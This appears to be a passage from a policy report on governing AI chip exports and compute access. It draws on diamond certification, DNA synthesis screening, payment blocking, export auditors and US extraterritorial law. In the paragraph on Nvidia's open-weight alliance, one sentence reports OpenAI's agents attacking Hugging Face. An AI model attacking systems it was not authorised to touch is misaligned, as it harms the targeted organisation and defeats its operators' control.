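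The Kimberley Process is difficult to reform because every voting government has to agree. The World Diamond Council's *With KP Falling Short of Consensus on New 'Conflict Diamonds' Definition* reports that an attempt to widen the definition of conflict diamonds failed in 2019, and that the council's president then argued that the industry's revised warranties would have to fill the gap. Campaigners had little faith in those warranties. In Amnesty International's *Diamond industry fails to clean up its act*, one campaigner urged the industry to stop treating respect for human rights as "an optional exercise". Governments tried again for three years, but a small number of them blocked the result in November 2025, according to Parker (2025), *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*.

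Davidson wants the Kimberley Process to adopt agreed steps leading to expulsion, backed by the UN Security Council and the International Criminal Court. He would also make trafficking in diamonds in breach of a Security Council embargo an international crime. His proposals follow the theory that persuasion needs to be backed by the threat of harsher measures.

By analogy, a warranty on every invoice for AI servers would be cheap to introduce. It would give honest resellers a reason to ask questions but would not stop a smuggler willing to lie about the buyer, unless someone later checked where the servers were.

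### Gene synthesis companies screen their orders

Companies that make DNA to order can see much more of what they are selling, because customers must send them the sequence. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts that in 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. In 2009, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Their announcement, reproduced in ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, put their combined share of world capacity at about 80%.

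Members follow a common protocol for screening sequences and customers, keeping records, and flagging problematic orders to the authorities. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* points out that the industry acted before the US government, which published its final guidance only in 2010.

The consortium has its main power over companies when they apply to join. Before joining, a provider must demonstrate that it can screen orders, but EBRC notes that the consortium requires no retesting afterwards. A member could therefore let its screening get worse without failing any test.

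The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) describes both the consortium's protocol and the US guidance as voluntary. The guidance suggested that providers refuse worrying orders and report them to the FBI, but no law required them to do so.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024) explains that from October 2024 US federal funding agencies would require researchers to buy only from providers who attested that they followed a federal screening framework. A provider that did not screen would therefore lose much of its academic business. Providers would have to update the attestation every year, and any that stopped complying would have to tell their federally funded customers and those customers' funders within 72 hours. But the funders were relying on the providers' word, and the requirement came from an executive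 order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The accuracy of the screening is difficult to assess because biological risks are very broad and their definitions ambiguous, according to a consortium working group in *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*. Coverage may not have improved much. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, but IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* puts its share of the industry at roughly 80%, the same share that the consortium's five founders had claimed. Both figures are rough, but if they are about right, a customer refused by every member can still try the remaining fifth of the industry.

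Screening orders is harder for a chip seller than for a DNA company. A dangerous sequence looks different from a harmless one, at least in principle, but a smuggler orders the same chips as a university, so the seller has to judge the buyer.

### Who could play the surgeon's part for compute

Chip designers are the obvious candidates, because there are few of them and nobody can build a large AI cluster without their products. But they often sell through distributors and server makers, and lose track of the chips early. They also lose a lot of revenue when they refuse an order. Secretariat's *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025) reports that a congressional subcommittee found some of the largest semiconductor manufacturers did not check all their distributors' export controls every year, and some did no routine audits of this kind.

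More audits might not have helped. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) argues that if a small group of bad actors is responsible for most of the diversion, easy, scripted audits of every distributor will have no appreciable effect. A company would do better to identify the risky distributors and examine them closely.

Server makers are closer to the buyer and know where they ship the machines. But several compete for the same orders, so one that refuses a customer may lose the sale to a rival.

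Cloud operators are best placed to monitor customers because they keep dealing with them after the sale, and they can also cut off the service. US law increasingly requires operators to check who their customers are, but a customer can still divide its work among several operators.

Engineers, like surgeons, have scarce skills, but they have much less control over whether work goes ahead. A hospital needs a licensed surgeon for every transplant, whereas a company can hire any competent person to install and run servers. An engineer who refuses to work for a suspicious customer can alert others but probably cannot stop the project.

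Chip designers have the most control over supply, while cloud operators see the most of what happens afterwards. A scheme that copied the surgeon's role would have to combine that control and visibility, even though designers and operators are different companies with different customers.

### What AI industry bodies require of their members

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit body of large AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members and sets out what a company must do to join:

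- It shows that it can develop or deploy the most advanced models at scale.
- It publicly acknowledges that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publishes its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them.
- It has safety reviews that can delay or suspend the deployment of a model.
- It supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
- It takes part in the Forum's activities and helps fund them for at least three years.

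None of these conditions restricts whom members may sell to, and the published criteria include no procedure for expelling a member. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also major cloud operators, so the Forum includes some of the companies best placed to control access to compute. But its criteria cover their models, not the customers who rent their chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is not listed as a member.

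The Forum does more to spread information. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories: vulnerabilities in models, dangerous capabilities, and threats, including people who try to gain unauthorised access. One developer can warn the others about an attacker, but each decides for itself what to do. The Forum is also small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $3 million in the 2025 financial year, which would not pay for much inspection.

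The main engineering and computing societies, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the Association for Computing Machinery, are closer to professional bodies. Both have codes of ethics and can expel members who breach them. In principle, they could expel an engineer who helped smuggle chips, but the codes are general and do not set rules for chip sales. Expulsion is also a mild penalty, because engineers can work without belonging to either society.

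Companies also signed several public pledges in late 2026. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the document lacked teeth. In December, Nvidia joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft in signing ten principles that came out of meetings hosted by King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. So far, a company that breaks one of these pledges seems to risk only its reputation.

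An industry body with real sanctions may follow. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but it can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and federal law requires most of them to belong to it, so they cannot leave and carry on as before.

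The AI companies' version might lack this feature. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight and later planned their own authority. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the companies would have to create the body without relying on the US government to lead. There was no sign of a launch by early December. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the success of a FINRA-style regulator will depend on its design. The design choices that matter most for controlling sales are probably whether a company can operate without joining and whether the rules cover its customers.

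Some industry bodies exist to spread models more widely. Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, and at least 38 companies had joined by the end of the month. The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026) reports that the members endorse open-weight models. Their case is partly about security. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, closed AI tools blocked some of the forensic work, and Hugging Face's staff used an open-weight model on their own machines to analyse the attack. The argument is reasonable, but Nvidia also sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models. An alliance with these aims is unlikely to punish a member for releasing weights.

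### The proposal for accredited export auditors

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a form of enforced self-regulation for chips. It argues that BIS cannot check enough shipments itself. BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all the goods it controls. The quality of the checks is also in doubt. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks that BIS makes after goods have arrived in China and Hong Kong. According to Parker Poe (2026), the audit found that BIS was not effectively monitoring some of them, and BIS accepted its recommendations.

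Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, sets out how private auditors could take on part of this work:

1. BIS makes an audit a condition of the export. It can put the condition in individual licences, or create an exception that lets exporters ship without a licence if an approved auditor oversees the goods.
2. BIS accredits the auditors and approves their audit plans. Accountancy firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, and manufacturers could all apply.
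3. The importer hires an accredited auditor. Auditors compete for this business, which should push them to find cheaper methods.
4. The auditor visits data centres at random, checks that the number of servers is right and picks a few for closer inspection. For AI chips, the main aim is to confirm who is using them and that nobody has moved them to a forbidden place.
5. The auditor tells BIS about any evidence that suggests a violation.
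6. BIS can penalise an auditor that does not carry out its plan.

Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of their purchase price. BIS would need three staff for two to five months to set up the programme, and six to 14 staff to run it. Grunewald calls the staffing figures highly uncertain.

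Seventy inspection visits a month come to 840 a year, so the budget allows roughly $3,000 for each visit. That looks low for a trip to a foreign data centre, although even ten times the budget would be only 0.05% of the price of the chips. The detection rate depends on how concentrated the chips are. If the million chips were spread evenly over about 140 sites and auditors chose sites at random, 420 visits in six months would give them a 95% chance of reaching any given site. That would also be the detection rate if they always noticed missing chips. If importers scattered the chips over thousands of small sites, auditors would have to make many more visits to achieve the same rate.

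In a later report from the same institute, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) is more cautious about inspections. She considers them effective but expensive, and would keep them for high-risk exports. Auditors could direct a video tour of a data centre instead, but the operator might stage it or use AI to fake the footage. They could also estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. This method is relatively cheap and almost immediate, but helps little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar suggests using it first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. She also confirms that no accreditation system for such auditors exists yet.

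One objection is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. An importer chooses its auditor and can switch the next year, so a firm that reports too many problems may lose clients. Under the proposal, however, BIS controls entry to the market, approves the plan for each audit and can punish an auditor that ignores it. An auditor with many clients has more to lose from a BIS penalty than from losing one importer's business.

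This reply addresses missed visits better than careless ones. An auditor can make every visit in the plan and count the racks, yet avoid asking who owns the company that rents them. It would help if BIS assigned auditors from a pool instead of letting importers choose them, and if its own officers revisited a small sample of sites to see what the auditors had missed. BIS should also be wary of accrediting manufacturers, since a chip company that audited its own customers would have a reason to overlook violations.

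Audits also take place after delivery. If an importer is a shell company that has already sold its servers to a smuggler, the auditor will find them gone, and BIS will have nobody worth fining. BIS and the supplier can still use the finding to turn away the people behind that company when they return under another name.

### How competition law limits a joint refusal to supply

A smuggler turned away by one supplier will try the next, so suppliers might want to refuse together. In the United States, this is risky because the Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can generally choose its own customers, as Nvidia did when it refused to sell to the cloud company Megaspeed. But if competitors agree to refuse the same customer, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott.

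Good intentions are not a complete defence for a industry body that organises a boycott. A guild of US dress manufacturers refused to supply shops that sold copies of its members' designs, and said it was protecting its members against piracy. In 1941 the US Supreme Court held that this did not justify the boycott.

The current dispute in AI is about agreements to slow development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see these as agreements between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing statutory exemptions give only partial protection. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

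AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Anthropic proposed a limited waiver for safety work, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies could cooperate without it. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports fears among lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. The same concern applies to chip sales, because a few suppliers allowed to refuse customers jointly could shut out competitors as well as smugglers.

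US officials have left some room for cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which the two federal competition agencies said companies could share technical information about cyber threats with little legal risk. This assurance did not cover competitively sensitive information, such as prices, output and customers. A shared list of suspected chip smugglers is information about customers, so the companies that most need to share such a list cannot safely rely on the statement. They could ask the Justice Department to review a narrowly defined scheme in advance, and would be safer if each company decided on every order independently.

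Suppliers could also report their suspicions to BIS and let it impose a licence requirement on the buyer. Each supplier would then refuse because the law forbids the sale without a licence, rather than because of an agreement with its competitors. This avoids most of the competition problem, but the suppliers would have to wait for BIS to investigate and act.

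## Bans on payment, finance and insurance

A bank has more reason to block a smuggler's payment than a supplier has to refuse the sale, because the bank usually loses only a fee and has a licence to protect. Governments have therefore often tried to stop a trade through the firms that handle its money, using three different rules.

### Paying, processing and financing

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they can see | What escapes it |
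|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on paying for the good | Buyer, seller or both | The whole deal, which they want to hide | Secret deals, gifts and theft |
| Ban on processing the payment | Banks, card networks, money transmitters | Payer, payee, amount, date and sometimes the seller's line of business | Cash, disguised payments, payment systems outside the rule |
| Ban on financing or insuring the trade | Lenders, investors, insurers | Contracts, business plans, collateral, sometimes the site itself | Buyers who use their own money and carry their own risk |

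A ban on payment is easy to write, but authorities still need a way to find violations, since the buyer and seller both keep quiet. A bank has less reason to hide a deal, but it also knows less about the deal because a payment record does not show what was sold.

Lenders and insurers can learn more because they read contracts before committing money and can insist on inspections. Israel, for example, bars insurers from reimbursing illegal transplants abroad. On a much larger scale, the G7 countries' oil price cap of December 2022 barred their insurers and shipping firms from handling Russian crude oil sold above $60 a barrel. Russia responded by moving much of its oil on old tankers insured elsewhere.

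### Card companies and internet cigarettes

In the early 2000s, hundreds of websites sold untaxed cigarettes to Americans, often without checking the buyer's age. Many operated from tribal lands or from abroad, where state officials had little power over them. In March 2005, state attorneys general and the federal agency for tobacco and firearms reached a voluntary agreement with the major card companies and PayPal, which stopped processing payments for these sites. Private carriers such as UPS agreed that October to stop delivering the cigarettes.

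Ribisl, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of State and Federal Government Agreements*, measured what happened next. They searched for cigarette sites every January, had two people record the payment and delivery methods each site advertised, and checked a year later which sites had closed. They also bought estimates of monthly visitors to the 50 busiest sites.

| Share of sites offering each method | January 2005, before the agreements | January 2006, after them |
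|---|---|---|
| Credit cards or PayPal | 99.2% | 37.4% |
| Cheques or money orders | 36.4% | 78.3% |
| UPS, FedEx or DHL | 32.2% | 5.6% |
| US Postal Service | 83.5% | 92.7% |

The sites switched to options the agreements did not cover. More sites closed than in earlier years, but so many new ones opened that the total rose from 664 to 762 before falling to 497 in January 2007. The busiest sites were less likely to stop accepting cards, and 61% of those still trading in January 2006 advertised card payment.

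Customers seem to have adapted less than sellers. Average monthly visitors to each of the 50 busiest sites fell from about 36,000 to 11,000 between the card agreement and the delivery agreement, and then to about 8,000. These figures allow for overall growth in internet traffic.

The card agreement probably caused much of this fall, though part of it would probably have happened anyway. Traffic had been flat in the year before the agreement. It then fell by 16% a month, with declines at nearly all the sites, including those that stayed open. But the 50 sites were the busiest in January 2005, and cigarette sites often closed quickly even before the agreements, so any group chosen at its peak would have lost visitors. Some customers may also have moved to new sites, which the study did not track. Ribisl and colleagues had data on visits but not on purchases, so it is unknown how far sales fell.

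Congress later closed the biggest gap with the Prevent All Cigarette Trafficking Act, signed in March 2010, which barred most cigarettes from the mail and required online sellers to check ages and pay taxes. But according to *Price, convenience, the buying experience, and other motivations for purchasing tobacco*, the share of young users who usually bought tobacco or e-cigarettes online rose from 2.5% in 2014 to 4.4% in 2017, as e-cigarettes spread. Congress did not extend the act to e-cigarettes until 2021.

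### The few banks behind spam

Sellers of counterfeit medicines, watches and software used to advertise through billions of spam emails. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of this business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months, traced the companies that supported the sites, and bought goods to find out which banks received the money.

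Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised by spam, weighted by spam volume. A seller who lost a web address could buy another for under a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. A new card-payment account was much harder to get. Levchenko and colleagues could not find a provider willing to open one in less than five days, and few banks would knowingly accept such sellers.

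When a buyer pays by card, the seller's bank asks the buyer's bank to approve the purchase over a network such as Visa. If the buyer later disputes the charge and the seller has vanished, the seller's bank has to cover the refund. Banks that take risky sellers therefore charge them high fees and commonly hold back 10% of their revenue for three to six months. A seller who loses the account may also lose the money held back.

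Manufacturers began to use this weakness in late 2011. A company would buy a counterfeit of its own product from a site and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked the effects using records of about 170 complaints and 429 successful purchases, made over two years from 40 sales programmes that each ran payments for many websites. In nearly every case, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

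The table below shows what happened when the researchers next bought from a programme after one of its accounts had stopped being used. The percentages combine some of the study's categories.

| Result of the next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
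| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints against pharmacies mostly led them to switch banks. On this measure, they were no more likely to stop trading than pharmacies that had lost an account for other reasons, although switching could cost them more than $1 million in withheld revenue. Software sellers were more likely to stop trading. The numbers are small, but sellers' messages support this finding. In late 2011, one wrote on a Russian-language forum that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed.

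McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign succeeded because one manufacturer targeted every programme and complained again each time a programme found a new bank. Banks eventually had little reason to accept these customers, since another complaint would follow within weeks. The pharmacy campaign was less complete, and it targeted a larger and more profitable trade.

Payment controls damaged the trade in counterfeit software most, even though sellers can copy the software for nothing and deliver it by download. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that payment controls could also limit services that attack websites for a fee, which have no physical product either. Payment controls can therefore restrict trade in goods that are easy to copy, unless the owner gives them away, as developers of open weights do.

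### The gambling law of 2006

The card agreements on cigarettes were voluntary, but Congress made blocking payments for unlawful online gambling a legal duty with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*. Under the act, a gambling business that knowingly accepts card payments, transfers or cheques for unlawful bets commits an offence punishable by up to five years in prison, but the gambler does not. The act also directs regulators to require payment systems to identify and block such payments.

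Regulators then had to decide what each payment system could realistically detect, and the Congressional Research Service's *Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (UIGEA) and Its Implementing Regulations* (2012) describes their conclusions. Card networks use codes for different types of business, so they can block a whole category. Firms such as PayPal and Western Union can look into a customer's business and watch for suspicious patterns. The machine-readable line on a cheque identifies the payer's bank and account but not the payee. Regulators therefore exempted most banks that handle cheques, wire transfers and automated bank transfers, and left the duty with those that deal directly with the gambling business. Banks did not have to comply until June 2010, almost four years after the act passed.

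Some companies left at once. Mark (2006), in *Gambling Sites Folding U.S. Hand*, reports that three of the largest gambling sites, all British companies listed on the stock market, reacted before the president had signed the bill. But Batt (2021) writes that offshore gambling continued largely without interruption until 15 April 2011. Both accounts can be true because a listed company has shareholders and directors whom US prosecutors can frighten, and its departure leaves customers for less cautious rivals.

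On that day in April, federal prosecutors charged 11 people connected with the three biggest poker sites. The sites had kept processing payments by deceiving banks. *Payment Processor for Online Poker Companies Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes how a middleman disguised hundreds of millions of dollars in poker payments as purchases from shops selling goods such as clothing and jewellery. CBS News' *3 online poker houses face fraud charges in NYC* reports that prosecutors also accused the companies of "effectively bribing" some banks, and obtained orders against more than 75 bank accounts in 14 countries.

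These sites shut down only after criminal charges, but the payment rules had helped create the conduct that was charged. A poker company that could no longer accept card payments openly had to lie to banks, and bank fraud is easier to prosecute than running a poker site from an island where poker is legal.

The wider trade recovered. A white paper by ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, cites an estimate that illegal offshore operators took about 75% of US online gambling revenue in the first half of 2024. The estimate comes from a firm that sells intelligence to the gambling industry, and licensed casinos benefit when the illegal market looks large. Even if the true share is half that, illegal sites have survived eighteen years of payment controls.

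### Other ways to pay

In all these trades, some sellers found another way to be paid. Spam pharmacies had their transactions labelled as groceries or cosmetics. About 90% of their payments carried the correct business code in 2010, but by mid-2012 close to 70% carried a false one. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental firm. Two others kept their accounts by removing the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could object to its misuse.

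Workarounds have their own drawbacks. Several pharmacies asked customers for a photo of their identity card to try to keep out undercover buyers, and one marketer complained that only about a tenth of his orders now went through. Software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin apparently failed to save their businesses, because their customers wanted to pay by card and could easily shop elsewhere.

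This evidence should be applied to AI chips with caution, because the customers in these studies were ordinary consumers making small purchases, and a little inconvenience was enough to put many of them off. A company that wants several thousand restricted chips will set up a shell company, wait for months or pay through multiple banks if it has to. Payment controls will probably deter such buyers much less, though banks have more reason to examine their large transfers.

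### Tornado Cash and software that nobody runs

Payment controls need somebody to refuse the payment. Tornado Cash was a test case because nobody is in a position to do so. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger for cryptocurrency. A user pays a fixed sum into a common pool and later withdraws the same sum to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that they paid in. The proof does not reveal which deposit was theirs, so nobody can follow the money through the pool. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main programs, which now run automatically for any user.

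In August 2022 the US Treasury put the Tornado Cash software on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use it. The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the software since 2019, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. Companies complied quickly. GitHub, which hosts program code, took down the project's pages, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze the coins held at the listed addresses, but the programs kept running.

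Six users sued, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law behind the sanctions allows the president to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges held that the unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody owned or controlled them or could keep others from using them. They accepted that criminals misused the software but said that updating the 1977 law was up to Congress.

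The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, and a month later a Texas district court declared the listing unlawful and barred its enforcement. Americans may therefore use the software in 2026, but the people who wrote it face more legal risk. A Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion, so prosecutors were free to seek a second trial on them.

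The court interpreted only one statute, and its ruling covers only programs that nobody can change, so the Treasury can still sanction a person, a company or software that someone controls. It can also still act against website hosts, coin issuers and exchanges, and most users depend on at least one of them. A mixer solves only part of a chip smuggler's problem, because the company selling the servers or renting out the chips usually wants dollars in a bank account.

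### What banks can see of chips and data centres

AI data centres are so expensive that many builders need outside money. A lender that puts hundreds of millions of dollars into one will want to know which chips it will contain, where they will be located and which tenants will pay the rent that repays the loan. Banks also see the rental payments, since customers usually pay for chips by the month or by the hour. A smuggler who resells servers must first pay for them, and must explain to a bank why, for example, a recently founded company is sending $50 million to a server maker.

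General Prohibition 10 of the US export regulations already bars anyone, including banks, from financing or servicing a controlled item if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. "Knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, so a bank cannot escape liability by deliberately ignoring the facts.

BIS explained what it expects in guidance to financial institutions in October 2024:

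- Before accepting a customer, and regularly afterwards, a bank should check whether BIS has placed the customer on one of its restricted lists. It should also check whether the customer has been shipping sensitive goods to Russia.
- A bank should review transactions after they have gone through, looking for warning signs such as a customer who will not say who the end user is or a last-minute change in who is paying.
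- If it finds a warning sign, it should resolve the matter before it handles more business for the same parties.
- It should screen cross-border payments in real time against the names of certain restricted parties. BIS does not generally expect it to search every payment for other signs of an export violation before letting it through.

The guidance suits banks, which process too many payments to investigate each one, but it means that a bank will often discover a suspicious sale only after the chips have left. The discovery is still useful, because American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. In November 2023 the Treasury's financial crime unit and BIS gave banks a common keyword to use in reports about export evasion, so that investigators could find those reports.

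In May 2025 BIS published guidance on AI chips. It listed warning signs for exporters and data centres, and cautioned that certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, had probably been made in breach of US rules. Anyone dealing in them risked violating General Prohibition 10. Since that provision covers financing, the warning applied to a bank lending for the purchase of Huawei servers as well as to the buyer.

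The November 2026 rule affects lenders mainly through their borrowers. If BIS refuses to let a foreign data centre keep serving a large Chinese tenant, the centre loses that rent and perhaps its ability to repay its loans. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), written by the law firm Katten for companies in this market, advises lenders to investigate export controls before they approve a loan. It also advises them to widen the promises they require from borrowers and the list of events that put a loan in default. It suggests that firms that bundle data-centre debts into securities consider telling investors about the rule. For data centres, it recommends contracts that forbid restricted use and resale and include rights to audit, suspend and terminate.

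If lenders follow this advice, they could become useful gatekeepers. A default clause lets a lender demand repayment without waiting for a prosecutor, and few data centres could survive that demand. Lenders also have their own motive to act because they want the loan repaid. But if a large tenant whose identity is unclear enables the borrower to pay on time, the lender has little reason to ask who the tenant is.

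Rental payments are harder to interpret than loans. The November rule applies from a capacity equal to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting that many would cost about $1.1 million a month. A bank would notice a payment of that size, but many companies have cloud bills as large. The payment record would not show how many chips the customer used or what for, and splitting the work among providers would make each payment smaller.

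Some of the trade does not pass through cautious banks. The largest cloud companies can pay for much of their equipment from their own income. A Chinese company can borrow from a Chinese bank, which has less reason to fear American regulators if it does little business in dollars. Finance controls are therefore likely to work best on mid-sized data centre operators outside China that depend on Western loans. Control over these operators is useful because they also matter for chip rental.

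### Wrongly refused customers

When a bank is unsure whether a payment is forbidden, refusing it is usually cheaper, because processing a forbidden payment may bring a heavy fine and turning away an honest customer loses only a little business. Regulatory penalties can be large. Schneier on Security notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission alone imposed $6.4 billion in penalties in 2022.

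The gambling law made this imbalance explicit. A bank that blocks a payment it reasonably believes to be unlawful is not liable to anyone, even if it is wrong. Regulators also concluded they had no power to make banks serve lawful gambling companies. A lawful operator could therefore lose its bank account and have no one to complain to.

Private agreements offer even less protection. Officials persuaded the card companies to stop serving cigarette sites, so a seller who checked ages and paid every tax had no statute to rely on. In the spam cases, a seller could lose its account and the money its bank was holding back after a manufacturer complained. Most of those sellers were plainly breaking the law, but the same procedure would work against a law-abiding one. Levchenko and colleagues note that some of the sales may have been legal in the countries where the banks were located.

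For compute, overcautious banks would probably hurt small cloud companies in countries such as Malaysia, and firms with Chinese owners or founders that have done nothing wrong. Katten lists a China-controlled affiliate and an opaque reseller among the arrangements that can trigger the licence requirement. A cautious bank could refuse every customer with a similar arrangement, which would also push honest companies towards lenders that ask fewer questions and report nothing to Washington.

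Governments could reduce these problems without giving up the controls. They could require banks to tell customers why they were refused, unless an investigation is under way, and give those customers a quick appeal to the regulator. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also let data centres submit their tenant lists for approval in advance, so that lenders could rely on its decision. Advance approval would require more staff than BIS now has, but without it the decision falls to bank employees who know little about chips and have strong reasons to refuse.

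## National laws that apply abroad

Lenders and data centres outside the United States have to study US chip rules because the US government applies them to chips anywhere in the world. Every state may make law for its own territory, but to regulate conduct elsewhere it needs some connection to that conduct, and other governments may consider the connection too weak.

### Nationality, origin and effects

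Nationality is the least disputed basis for applying a national law abroad. A state may regulate what its citizens do in other countries, and the Council of Europe's convention on organ trafficking relies on this. US export law does the same through restrictions on "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone in the country. Since October 2022, US persons have needed a licence to support the making of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories, including by servicing machines, even if they supply nothing American. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers in China. But an employer can often avoid the restriction by giving the work to someone who is not a US person.

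In May 2025 BIS warned that US persons might need a licence to help train an AI model for a company based in China if they knew the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

The United States also claims authority over goods because of their origin, so it can control the resale of American goods abroad. The law covers a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25% (the "de minimis" threshold). Under the foreign direct product rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control a product with no American parts if its maker used US technology or equipment.

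Other governments object most when a country claims authority over conduct abroad because of its effects at home. In 1945 a US appeals court held that American competition law could apply to foreign companies that had agreed abroad to limit aluminium production, if they intended to affect imports into the United States and did so. Controls based on where a customer has its headquarters follow similar reasoning, since the US government is worried about how a Chinese company might use the computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites advanced weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation to justify its November 2026 rule.

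However, the headquarters controls match effects only loosely, because they apply only to items already subject to US law because of their origin. BIS could not use them against a data centre whose chips were designed and made without US technology, no matter how dangerous its customers were.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. A chip that goes from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and then to a buyer in Indonesia may never enter the United States. Under the version of the rule that covers advanced computing, BIS can still control it if it meets two tests:

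- The chip is a direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a factory where an essential machine is such a product.
- The chip, or the server that contains it, is powerful enough to appear on the list of controlled items.

Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so almost every powerful AI chip meets the US rules' manufacturing test. A controlled foreign-made chip remains subject to those rules even when it is built into a foreign-made board or server (National Law Review, 2026).

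The rule's strength became clear in 2020, when BIS used a version of it against Huawei and TSMC stopped making chips for the company, one of its largest customers. BIS extended the rule to advanced chips for China in 2022 and to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The version for advanced chips now applies to shipments to any country, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the decision to keep that worldwide scope a major development.

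Foreign factories obey the American rule mainly because they need American machines, spare parts and engineers. The rule would be much weaker if they could buy equally good equipment elsewhere, and it gives them a reason to look for other suppliers.

### Controls that follow the customer's headquarters

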